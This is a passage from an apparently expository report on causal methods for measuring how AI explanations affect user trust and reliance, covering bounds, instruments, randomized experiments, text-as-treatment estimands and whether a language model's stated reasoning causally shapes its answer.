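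The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. They rule out some claims, such as the claim that reading an explanation makes 80% of users trust a model they would otherwise distrust. But when cause and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, the interval is always one unit wide and includes zero, so without further assumptions no log of this sort can establish even the direction of the effect.

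Two assumptions narrow the interval. If reading an explanation never lowers anyone's trust in the model, the effect can't be negative, and the interval becomes [0, 0.7]. If readers would trust the model at least as often as non-readers whether everybody read or nobody did, the effect can't exceed the raw gap of 0.4. Under both assumptions, the effect lies in [0, 0.4].

Both assumptions could be false here. An explanation can lower trust in a model, as the evidence interface in *PaperTrail* did, perhaps by showing people the model's mistakes. Spillner and colleagues' timings suggest that people read explanations mainly when they disagree with an answer, so those who read them may well trust the model less to begin with.

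### How strong an unobserved cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis starts from the observed association and asks how strong an unobserved cause would have to be to produce it. One simple method supposes that the unobserved cause U is a trait that each user either has or lacks. Let δ be the share of readers who have U minus the share of non-readers who have it. Let γ be the amount by which U raises the probability of trust, and suppose that this is the same for readers and non-readers. Then

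observed gap = effect of reading + γ × δ

The last term is the bias. We can check this against the first table in this report, where experience was the shared cause. Four-fifths of the openers and one-fifth of the others had high experience, so δ = 0.6. High experience raised the share who trusted the model by 40 points in both groups, so γ = 0.4. The bias is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 24 points, which equals the raw gap of 34 points minus the adjusted effect of 10.

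In the two-model example the gap is 0.4, so U explains all of it only if γ × δ = 0.4. Neither γ nor δ can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.4. A trait that is 30 percentage points more common among readers than non-readers can't account for the whole gap, however much it affects trust. A trait that is 50 points more common would have to raise the probability of trust by 80 points. In Model B, the extreme case, every reader is an enthusiast and no non-reader is, so δ = 1 and γ = 0.4.

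The company can use a recorded cause to judge how much an unobserved one might matter. If the unobserved cause were as strong as experience was in the earlier table, the effect of reading would still be 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16. The formula can't show whether a stronger cause exists, so the company has to judge that from what it knows about its users. Prior trust worries me most. People who trust a model today mostly trusted it yesterday, so a γ of 0.7 would not be surprising. With that γ, prior trust would explain the whole gap if it were 57 percentage points more common among readers than among non-readers. That would be a very large difference, but not an impossible one for a panel that users have to seek out.

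Several weaker confounders can also add up to a strong one, so it is not enough to dismiss them one at a time. But the method turns the objection that there could be a confounder into a specific claim about how common a trait is in two groups and how much it affects trust. People can argue about these quantities and sometimes measure them.

### A randomized default as an instrument

The company can estimate the effect better if it is willing to change the software slightly. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each user, whether the panel is open or closed by default. Users can still open or close it themselves. When the panel is open by default, 70% of users read the reasoning and 62% trust the model, compared with 30% and 58% when it is closed by default.

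The default is an instrument if it affects trust only by changing who reads. Dividing its effect on trust by its effect on reading gives

(0.62 − 0.58) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10

This is the effect on users who read the explanation only if the panel is already open. The other users either always read it or never read it, assuming nobody reads only when the panel is closed. Under that assumption, 30% of users always read, because that is the share who read with the panel closed, and another 30% never read, because that is the share who ignore an open panel. The default determines whether the remaining 40% read.

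| Group | Share of users | Trust, panel open | Trust, panel closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always read | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Read only if the panel is open | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Never read | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All users | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The default does not change what the first and last groups read, so it does not change their trust. The whole difference of 0.04 comes from the middle group, whose trust rises by 0.10.

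These figures fit the original data. If half of the users get each default, then half of all users read, and 80% of readers and 40% of non-readers trust the model. Most of the raw gap exists because people who always read are much more trusting than people who never read. The results of the coin toss also rule out both of the original models. If model A were right and reading raised everybody's probability of trust by 0.4, the default would change trust by 0.16. If model B were right, the default would have no effect on trust.

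Statisticians call the figure of 0.10 a local average treatment effect, because it applies only to the people whom the instrument moves. Locher, Stensrud and Sarvet (2025), in *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables*, give a formula for how far it is from the average effect on everybody:

local effect − overall effect = share not moved × (effect on those moved − effect on the others)

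In the example, the share of users not moved is 0.6. If reading the explanation does not affect these users' trust, the overall effect is 0.04. But we never observe always-readers without the explanation or never-readers with it, so the data do not reveal the effect on either group. If their unobserved trust can take any value from 0 to 1, the overall effect is between −0.08 and 0.52. This range is narrower than [−0.3, 0.7] but still includes zero.

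### Whether the default is a good instrument

The coin toss guarantees that the default shares no cause with trust. The default must also change how many people read the explanation, and defaults can have large effects. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) describes mind-mapping software that showed 4,332 new users a settings page and randomly set whether its options were already ticked. When the boxes were ticked, 61% of users accepted personalized recommendations, compared with 22% when they were not. The options had nothing to do with explanations, and leaving a box ticked takes less effort than reading a page of reasoning, so the default for an explanation panel would probably affect fewer people.

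The premise that the default affects trust only through reading is harder to defend. An open panel may reassure people who never read it, because a model that shows its working looks honest or hard-working. Even a small effect like this distorts the estimate a lot, because the calculation divides it by 0.40. If the sight of the panel raises everybody's trust by 0.02, the effect of reading on the middle group is 0.05 rather than 0.10, and if it raises trust by 0.04, the effect of reading is zero.

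The evidence that this happens is suggestive. *Watching AI Think* (2026) cites a study in which a brain icon that signalled "thinking" and short statements of what the chatbot believed together strengthened users' sense that the system was behaving as expected. That sense is not quite trust, and users presumably read the statements. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found that people's preference for an answer was about as strongly associated with the number of irrelevant citations in it (a coefficient of 0.27) as with the number of citations that supported its claims (0.29). One explanation is that many people notice citations without checking them, and they may treat a panel of reasoning the same way.

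The company could test the premise by adding a third randomly assigned version, in which the panel is open but contains only a heading. If users trust the model more with this version than with the panel closed, the default is not a valid instrument for reading. The estimated effect of the default, 0.04, would still be valid because the default was assigned at random, whether or not anybody reads. That estimate may be more useful than the effect of reading to a company deciding how to set the panel.

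Some users may open a closed panel out of curiosity but shut an open one because it is in the way, which breaks the assumption that nobody reads the explanation only when the panel is closed by default. And if the log counts every open panel as read, the default will seem to change reading by 70 percentage points (from 30% to 100%) instead of 40, and the estimate will shrink from 0.10 to about 0.06.

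Even when the instrument is sound, analysts often describe the result too broadly. Locher and colleagues reviewed 309 studies that used instruments and were published between 2019 and 2023 in leading journals of economics, political science, epidemiology and medicine. Of these, 299 estimated a local effect, though only 18 indicated any particular interest in one. In 183 of the 299 (61%), at least one section contained a claim that only the overall effect could support, and 145 had no explicit statement that the estimate was local. None of the 309 put bounds on the overall effect.

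These counts depend on how one reads a paper's prose, and a single author classified the papers. But the rules were fairly lenient. They allowed a bare statement that a treatment "has a positive effect", because that is true if the treatment helps at least one person. Of the studies based on randomized trials, 27% overreached, compared with 65% of those based on natural experiments.

Locher and colleagues also show that a positive local effect does not establish a positive effect for everyone in the study. Using data on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, they estimated that enrolment raised the proportion of people who saw a primary care doctor by 0.19 among those whose enrolment the instrument changed. The bounds on the effect for everyone ran from −0.29 to 0.42, so the overall effect could have been negative or positive. With data on a cholesterol drug, the local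 effect was 0.76 and the bounds were 0.39 to 0.78, so the overall effect was clearly positive.

In the panel example, the company can conclude that reading raised trust by 10 points among users who read only when the panel was open, but it can't generalize that estimate to all users.

### Studies of deployed systems

Most evidence about explanations and trust comes from people who know they are in a study. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) surveyed 97 user studies of explanations and found mixed effects on trust. Studies of systems in everyday use have the advantage of observing people with real stakes and established habits. The ones described here answer useful questions, but none identifies the effect of reading an explanation on trust in the model.

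*Understanding User Behavior For Document Recommendation* (Xu, Awadallah and colleagues, 2020) uses logs from office.com, where Microsoft recommends documents with a short reason, such as that a colleague has commented on the file. For two weeks in 2019, the site chose at random among the top four valid reasons for each document it showed to a sample of users. One outcome was the "recognize rate". Of the recommended documents that users went on to open, this is the share they opened from the recommendations rather than by another route.

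Documents labelled as shared by others had the highest recognize rate, and documents labelled as commented on by others had the lowest. These were largely different documents, because the site can mention a comment only if there is one. When Xu and colleagues compared only documents for which both labels were valid, the order reversed. The document was a common cause of the label and the behaviour, and randomizing among the valid labels removed this confounding only when the comparison held the set of valid labels fixed.

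Even the corrected comparison shows only which reason works better, not whether giving a reason works better than giving none. Xu and colleagues always showed an explanation because they feared that leaving it out would make the site worse for users. They also kept only visits in which the user opened a document within three minutes. If the wording of a reason affects whether people open anything, this filter introduces selection bias. The outcomes all measure use rather than trust.

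Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, came closer to measuring an attitude. Counsellors at a European public employment agency saw an algorithm's estimate of each person's risk of long-term unemployment, kept or changed it, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. Counsellors at three randomly chosen job centres also saw the six features that contributed most to the estimate, while those at three other centres did not.

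Wan and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. They first inferred which features counsellors generally regarded as important. Then, separately for centres with and without explanations, they measured how much confidence differed between cases where the algorithm's top features overlapped a lot with the counsellors' own and cases where they overlapped little. This difference was 0.28 points larger in the centres with explanations when high overlap meant four or more shared features and low overlap meant none, but only 0.03 points larger when low overlap meant two or fewer. They concluded that explanations that confirm what people already believe make them more confident.

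The design assumes that, without explanations, the difference between the two kinds of case would have been the same in both sets of centres. Random assignment makes this more plausible, but with only three centres on each side, chance could easily have produced a difference. The significance test does not rule this out, because it shuffled individual cases as if each had been randomized separately. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test that shuffled whole centres could not give a p-value below 0.05. Wan and colleagues reply that the effect grew with the difference in overlap, which they think unlikely if the centres merely differed from one another. This is a fair point, but it does not make up for the small number of centres. The estimate also shows how the effect of explanations varies between cases rather than how large it is overall. Finally, confidence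 in one's own final assessment is not the same as trust in the algorithm, particularly after overriding it.

Search Arena, the website behind Miroyan and colleagues' results on citations, did not randomize explanations. Visitors asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models side by side and could vote for the better one. A major advantage over an ordinary log is that the same person judges both answers to the same question, so prior trust, expertise, stakes and difficulty can't differ between the two. But the answers can still differ in quality. A model that searches more widely may both cite more sources and find better information, which would make people prefer answers with many citations even if they ignored the citations. The site collected 12,652 votes from 24,069 conversations, and Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone chooses to vote. They call their analysis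 "purely correlational rather than causal".

Companies often release features in some countries before others, so countries without the feature can also serve as a comparison group. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this approach to study an AI writing tool rather than an explanation. It compared petitions from the United States, Great Britain and Canada with petitions from Australia, the control, over 65 weeks before the release and 11 weeks after it. The wording of the petitions changed, but their outcomes did not improve.

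A company could study a reasoning panel in the same way. If trust rose from 0.55 to 0.61 in countries with the panel, and from 0.54 to 0.56 elsewhere over the same period, the estimated effect would be 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. This assumes that trust would have followed parallel trends in both groups of countries without the panel. Similar trends before the release support the assumption, but the assumption would fail if the company launched the panel together with a better model. The 0.04 would be the effect of having access to the panel. To estimate the effect of reading it, the company would have to treat the release as an instrument and again assume that the panel has no effect on people who don't read it.

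## What randomized display of explanations establishes

A randomized default still leaves users free to open or close the panel. If an experimenter takes that choice away and tosses a coin to decide who sees an explanation at all, the coin toss replaces every other cause of display. No back-door path then connects display (D) with trust (T), so

P(t | do(d)) = P(t | d)

and the difference in trust between the groups estimates the effect of display. Chance can still make the groups differ, though by less as they get larger. The experimenter does not have to record the shared causes, or even know what they are.

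### The effect that a coin toss identifies

Randomized display of explanations identifies how showing a particular text in a particular interface affects the trust of the people who took part, compared with what the other group saw. This is narrower than "the effect of explanations on trust". For example, the same explanation might raise trust relative to a bare answer but lower it relative to an answer with a confidence score.

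The estimand is also the effect of displaying an explanation, not of reading it. People who barely glance at an explanation, as Spillner and colleagues' participants often did, still count as having been shown it. Excluding them would reintroduce confounding, because the remaining participants chose to read the explanation, while the control group still includes people who would not have read it.

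Participants who quit can cause a similar problem. Suppose 100 people see a long explanation, 100 see only the answer, and half of each group trusts the model. If 20 distrustful people in the first group find the explanation tedious and leave, 50 of the remaining 80 trust the model. The explanation then seems to have raised trust from 50% to 62.5%. The assignment was random, but the analyst has conditioned on staying in the study, which depends on both the display and trust.

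### Acceptance of correct and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation that users of language models now see. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but could not check the answer themselves. Random assignment put each participant in one of five groups, which saw

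- the model's answer alone;
- the answer with the reasoning trace, the full chain of thought that the model DeepSeek R1 wrote before answering;
- the answer with a summary of that trace by another model, GPT-4o-mini;
- the answer with an argument that it was correct, which a third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards;
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also written afterwards.

Each group had 25 people. Each participant judged whether eight answers were correct (four were) and lost $0.25 of a $2 bonus for each misjudgment. Four of the problems were the same for all participants, and the rest were drawn at random from a larger set. Participants also rated their trust on a seven-point scale, but the main results concern their judgments of correctness, which are closer to reliance than to trust.

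| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". They conclude that traces and after-the-fact arguments increase it, and that both make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support only part of this. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of correct answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. But the trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation.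 Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people who saw only the answer could not tell correct answers from wrong ones. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations helped people tell them apart.

The paper also describes the two-sided display as the only one that improved judgments of both correct and wrong answers, but the summary improved both too, by smaller amounts.

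The samples are too small to estimate these effects precisely. Each percentage in the first two columns rests on about 100 judgments. If we treat those judgments as independent, the 95% interval for the trace's effect on acceptance of correct answers runs from about 2 to 27 percentage points. The interval for the two-sided arguments' effect on acceptance of wrong answers runs from −21 to 7 points, so the apparent benefit could be due to chance. Both intervals should probably be wider, because each person contributed four judgments to each percentage.

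False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong, which the experimenters set at half the time. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a model that was right 90% of the time, false trust would be about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with the trace. Acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers are easier to interpret, because the experimenters decided which answers would be wrong before anyone saw an explanation.

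One further analysis relies on participants' own ratings of the traces, which were not randomly assigned. When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged 55.8% of answers correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues infer that more convincing explanations make people worse at spotting errors. But a prior belief could have produced both the rating and the acceptance, since someone who already believes an answer may be readier to call the reasoning behind it helpful.

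### Dependence on the task and the information available

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) studied counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. A point explanation might tell a user that the model would have valued a house €50,000 lower if its living area had been 20 square metres smaller. An interval explanation gives a range instead, such as 15 to 25 square metres smaller. The 236 participants saw point explanations, interval explanations, scores for the importance of each feature, or no explanation. The abstract calls the design within-subjects, but each participant was in only one of these groups.

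The study had three blocks. For 20 houses, participants saw the model's valuation with the explanation for their group and estimated the true price. For the next 20, they guessed both the true price and the model's valuation before seeing either. For the last 30, they chose whether the model or they themselves would estimate the price. Accurate estimates in this block improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. Röber and colleagues used this choice to measure trust, but this report calls it reliance. No explanations appeared in the last block, so the estimand is the effect of earlier explanations on later decisions to delegate.

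When participants could see all ten features of the house, those who had seen interval explanations chose the model significantly more often than the control group, and the other two groups did not. In the half of the trials where the experimenters hid three features, the groups did not differ significantly. Everyone relied on the model more than half of the time in those trials, perhaps because they had less information of their own, so an explanation may have had less effect on their choices.

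The claim that interval explanations increase reliance therefore needs the qualifier "when users have the full information". Even so, a significant result in one half of the trials and a non-significant one in the other do not prove that hiding features changed the effect. For the same reason, the study does not establish that interval explanations work better than point explanations. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, although their abstract claims that intervals are clearly superior. They also found that men relied on the model less than women, which they call an "effect" of gender. They could not assign gender, so this result is an association, and they suggest that unmeasured traits such as anxiety about AI may explain it.

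In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied the conditions in five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. Explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in easy mazes. In harder mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when given explanations, and the effect was larger when the explanations were easier to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that earlier studies often found no effect because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. If they are right, asking for the effect of explanations makes little sense without specifying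 the task.

### Separating display from content

If a randomized experiment shows that an explanation raises trust, the reasons in the text may have convinced people, or seeing any explanation may have reassured them. An experiment that only compares showing the explanation with showing none cannot distinguish these two effects.

Medical researchers face a similar problem and use placebos. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found 11 studies of computer systems that compared a sham treatment with a baseline. It distinguishes these from studies that compare a sham with a working system. One experiment it describes gave people buttons that only appeared to control their social media content. The buttons still increased people's feeling of control and their trust in the system.

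An experiment on explanations could show one group only the answer, a second group the answer with a sham explanation, and a third the answer with the real explanation. If 50%, 57% and 60% of these groups, respectively, trusted the model, the sham explanation would have raised trust by seven percentage points and the real content would have added three more.

Choosing a good sham explanation is hard. An explanation copied from another question has the right length and tone, but users who notice that it is irrelevant may trust the model less than if they had seen no explanation. The comparison with the real explanation would then overstate the effect of its content. A vague text ("the model considered all the relevant information") avoids this problem but is shorter and less specific than a real explanation. The measured effect of "content" therefore includes the effect of any feature that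 the sham lacks.

### Text as a treatment

Any claim about a property of the text, such as whether it gives a specific reason, is similarly ambiguous. Texts that give reasons also tend to be longer, more fluent and more confident. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the trace and the argument for the answer differed in length, style, order of writing and the model that wrote them. Random assignment identifies the effect of each whole text, but not which of these differences mattered.

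Researchers who treat text as a cause have defined two separate estimands for this situation. They split a text into the property of interest, a, which is present (1) or absent (0), and everything else, r. If T is trust, then

natural effect = Σ_r E[T | a=1, r] P(r | a=1) − Σ_r E[T | a=0, r] P(r | a=0)

isolated effect = Σ_r (E[T | a=1, r] − E[T | a=0, r]) P*(r)

The natural effect of a text property lets the text's other features vary as they usually do with that property. The isolated effect uses the same distribution of those features, P*, for both groups of texts being compared. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) points out that randomly assigning readers to texts removes confounding from outside the text, such as a tendency for enthusiasts to pick longer explanations. Random assignment does not remove correlations between the property and other features of the text.

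In this invented example, length is the only other feature that matters. Each figure is the share of readers who trust the model.

| | Gives a reason | Gives no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long text | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Short text | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If 80% of the texts with a reason are long, but only 20% of the texts without one are, the two averages are

0.65 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.62

0.60 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.48

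and the natural effect is 14 points. The isolated effect is 5 points, because a reason adds 0.05 at either length. Length accounts for the other 9 points, even if every reader got a text at random. This is the adjustment formula again, with features of the text in place of traits of the user, and it needs the same positivity condition. If every text with a reason is long, no data can show what a short one would do.

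The right estimand depends on the purpose. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which often comes with positive emotion, so the natural effect of optimism includes some of the effect of the emotion. It still estimates natural effects because they reflect how people actually write. A company that wants to know what will happen if its model starts giving reasons also needs the natural effect, because giving reasons will make the responses longer, but someone who claims that the reasons themselves persuaded people needs the isolated effect.

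The property a writer intends to convey can also differ from the one a reader perceives. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) distinguishes the effect of telling a writer to be polite from the effect of changing whether the reader perceives politeness, and shows how to recover the first from the second under certain assumptions. Similarly, a developer can instruct a model to sound confident, but users may not notice the change, and the model may alter its arguments as well as its tone.

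Experimenters can get closer to an isolated effect in several ways. They can collect many texts, record their other features and adjust for them, but a feature they fail to record still confounds the comparison. They can write texts in every combination of the features they care about. Röber and colleagues did something like this by showing each kind of explanation as sentences, a table or a picture, and assigning the format separately from the kind of explanation. Experimenters can also edit one property of an existing text, then check that nothing else changed.

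### Agreement and sound reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, used the editing approach. They had a model write step-by-step reasoning about 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short description, ending in a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. For each scenario they prepared one version whose verdict matched an existing dataset's label and one whose verdict contradicted it. They left some of the reasoning unedited and edited the rest to omit a necessary step, contradict itself or mention something not in the scenario. Separately, they made the wording hedged ("might", "possibly"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

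Each of 800 people saw one text and reported whether the reasoning contained an error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Trust, verdict matches label | Trust, verdict contradicts label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
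| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

The verdict affected trust more than the quality of the reasoning did. Trust averaged 3.02 for a system that gave the usual verdict with an invented detail, and 1.97 for one that gave the opposite verdict with clean reasoning. Across participants, trust correlated at 0.82 with agreement and at −0.45 with reporting an error. Park and colleagues describe agreement as the dominant influence on trust.

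Changing the verdict lowered trust by about 2.5 points when the reasoning was clean. This is an effect of the assigned text, because the experimenters set the verdict. They could only measure agreement, so its correlation of 0.82 with trust has several possible explanations. Agreement might raise trust, people might defer to a system they trust, or people who like AI might rate both highly. Placing the two questions next to each other on the same scale could also add to the correlation.

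The verdict may not be a valid instrument for agreement, even though the experimenters assigned it and it strongly affected how far people agreed. An instrument must affect trust only through agreement, but the verdict may also have changed trust by making the reasoning look bad. Each verdict needed its own chain of reasoning, and even when the reasoning was clean, 27% of people reported an error in it if the verdict contradicted the label, compared with 4% if it matched.

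The same caution applies to error detection. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, trust ratings averaged 1.99 for those who reported an error and 3.12 for those who missed it. Park and colleagues note that they measured detection rather than assigning it, and that their data do not show that agreement makes people less attentive.

The evidence for the effect of the edits is stronger. Two annotators found the intended error in 95.8% of edited texts and an additional, unintended one in 3.3%. But each scenario had only one type of error, so comparing contradictions with clean reasoning also compares different scenarios. Tone was assigned randomly, independent of error type. Confident wording reduced the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%, but average trust was 2.70 with either wording. Both percentages include the clean texts, so some of the fall may come from fewer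 false alarms.

### Whether trust can reveal faithfulness

People's trust in an explanation does not establish that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and note that an explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by humans. Its explanations may well sound right, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the model decided. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reports the view of several researchers that human evaluations measure persuasiveness and can hardly assess faithfulness.

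For a single exchange, we can turn this view into an argument about identifiability. It has two premises:

1. The user's trust depends only on the question q, the answer a, the text r and the user's own traits.
2. Two models, M₁ and M₂, give the same answers and texts with the same probabilities but use different internal processes, and the texts are faithful to only one of them.

If a coin toss decides which model a user gets, then

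P(t | q, M₁) = Σ P(t | q, a, r) P(a, r | q, M₁) = Σ P(t | q, a, r) P(a, r | q, M₂) = P(t | q, M₂)

where the sums run over all answers and texts. The first and last steps use the first premise, and the middle step uses the second. Trust in the two models has the same distribution, so no number of participants can tell us which model is faithful. Replacing trust with reliance changes nothing, because the user's actions rest on the same information.

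In the earlier loan example, a model that used income and a model that used the postcode could both produce an explanation that attributes the refusal to low income. A user who sees one refusal and its explanation cannot tell which model produced them.

The first premise fails if users know something else about the model, such as an audit that found it relies on postcodes. But then the information about faithfulness comes from the audit, which researchers could read themselves. The second premise can fail for particular texts. Reasoning that argues for one answer and ends with another, or that cites a document the model never received, contains evidence against its own faithfulness. Participants may be good at noticing this, but the evidence is again in the text, which researchers could also read.

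Trust could also correlate with faithfulness across many models if faithful explanations happened to be clearer or more detailed. Researchers could discover that correlation only by measuring faithfulness separately, for instance by editing the stated reasoning. Such tests are imperfect proxies too, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

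The helpfulness ratings in the experiment by Palod and colleagues illustrate that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Participants said that the argument for the answer helped them understand how the model reached it in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. A different model wrote the argument after receiving only the question, the answer, and an instruction to explain why the answer was correct, so it had no access to the process it seemed to describe. The trace may not have been faithful either, but the model that answered the question wrote it before answering.

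In an older experiment, *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) held the model fixed and changed the explanation. They built a set of rules for predicting which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The rules used race and gender, which law students had said such a system should ignore. Lakkaraju and Bastani then randomly showed 41 of the students either the actual rules or one of three simplified descriptions of them, and asked whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

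| What the students saw | Would trust the system |
|---|---|
| The actual rules | 9.1% |
| A description with race, gender and criminal record | 10% |
| A description with none of these | 70% |
| A description with criminal record but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between groups is large. All three descriptions, including the misleading ones, gave the same predictions as the real rules in more than 97% of cases. The misleading ones could do this because features correlated with race and gender could replace them in the rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading explanation can match a model's predictions perfectly. For example, if two features always have the same value, an explanation that cites the first will match every prediction of a model that uses the second, but it will be wrong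 about which feature the model used.

### Users who test an explanation

The argument above covers a single exchange, and a user who keeps using the model may learn more. If the loan model's explanation cites a low income, the applicant can resubmit the form with a higher income and the same postcode. A second refusal does not show whether the explanation was wrong, since the new income may still be too low. But if the model refuses at every income and approves as soon as the postcode changes, the explanation was wrong. The two loan models give different outputs for these new applications, so the second premise no longer holds for the whole conversation, and users can come to trust one model more than the other.

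*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise holds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it and must rely on evidence that the explanation cannot shape. Unlike a reader's impression of the text, a model's response to a new case meets the second condition, at least when the earlier explanation is not among the model's inputs.

When income and postcode always go together, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, ordinary use can't separate their effects on the model's output, so the user has to invent an applicant with an unusual combination of the two. If two models would give the same outputs for every possible input, questioning can't distinguish them.

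Trust reflects an explanation's faithfulness only if users also test the explanation and change their minds when it fails. Suppose that 60% of users initially trust each of two loan models, that 30% of users run a good test, and that among those who do, trust in the model with the unfaithful explanation falls from 60% to 20%. Average trust in that model would fall by 0.3 × 40 = 12 percentage points, to 48%. If nobody ran a test, trust in the two models would be equal, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that both explanations were equally faithful.

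There is little direct evidence on what users do. Lakkaraju and Bastani let another six law students explore different explanations of the bail system, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the system. This result is promising, but there were only six students, they were not randomly assigned to explore, and they questioned explanations rather than trying new cases on the system itself. In the house-price study, participants guessed the model's valuation 20 times and saw the true figure after each guess. Even so, people who received explanations predicted the valuations no better than the control group, so they may not have understood the explanations well enough to notice a wrong one.

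## When stated reasoning can be shown to affect the answer

Whether a model's stated reasoning produced its answer is a separate question from whether users trust it. The first question is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can often record everything a language model received but not everything that influences a person.

### How a language model generates text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe the process as a causal model. Leaving aside the rule for when to stop, step i has three equations:

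Dᵢ = f_D(Sᵢ₋₁)

Tᵢ = f_T(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ followed by Tᵢ

Here Sᵢ₋₁ is all the text so far, including the prompt. The function f_D, the neural network with its weights, turns that text into a probability for every possible next token. The sampler f_T then picks a token, Tᵢ, using random noise Uᵢ, and the text with Tᵢ added becomes the input to the next step. The prompt and the noise terms are all independent of one another.

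We can group the tokens into the prompt Z, the reasoning X and the answer Y. The equations become

X = f(Z, U_X)

Y = g(Z, X, U_Y)

and the graph has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. It has no arc between X and Y, because U_X and U_Y are independent and neither equation has any other input. The weights are constants inside f and g, provided that the same model produced every case.

An arrow in a causal diagram may have no effect on a given task. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a "causal chain", in which the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning, from a "common cause" structure, in which the prompt affects both but the reasoning does not affect the answer. It describes the model as reasoning in the first case and explaining in the second. A later paper, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues,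 2025), adds that language models are fully connected to some extent by design, so their behaviour is most likely a mixture of the two.

### Identification when the record is complete

The prompt is the only common cause of the reasoning and the answer in this graph, so it satisfies the back-door criterion. The short proof below builds on Chatzi and colleagues' equations but does not come from their paper. If someone sets the reasoning to x for a given prompt z, the answer is g(z, x, U_Y), so

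P(y | do(x), z) = P(g(z, x, U_Y) = y)

If the model happens to write x itself, then

P(y | x, z) = P(g(z, x, U_Y) = y | Z = z, f(z, U_X) = x) = P(g(z, x, U_Y) = y)

The condition drops out in the last step because it concerns only the prompt and the noise in the reasoning, and U_Y is independent of both. Therefore

P(y | do(x), z) = p(y | z, x)

where p(y | z, x) is the probability that the model gives answer y after the text z and x.

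Suppose a loan model refuses a particular application 90% of the time after writing that the income is too low, and 40% of the time after writing that the income is sufficient. If each statement is one exact text and the rest of the context is the same, the first text raises the probability of refusal by 50 percentage points compared with the second. No further randomization is needed because the sampler already draws the reasoning at random, with probabilities that depend only on the prompt.

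Anyone who can run the model can carry out do(x) literally. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that has said its favourite colour is blue. Replacing "blue" with "purple" and letting the model continue is a causal intervention. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) does the same to a single step in the middle of the reasoning and has the model regenerate all the later steps. This gives the total effect of the edited step, including its effect through the steps that follow.

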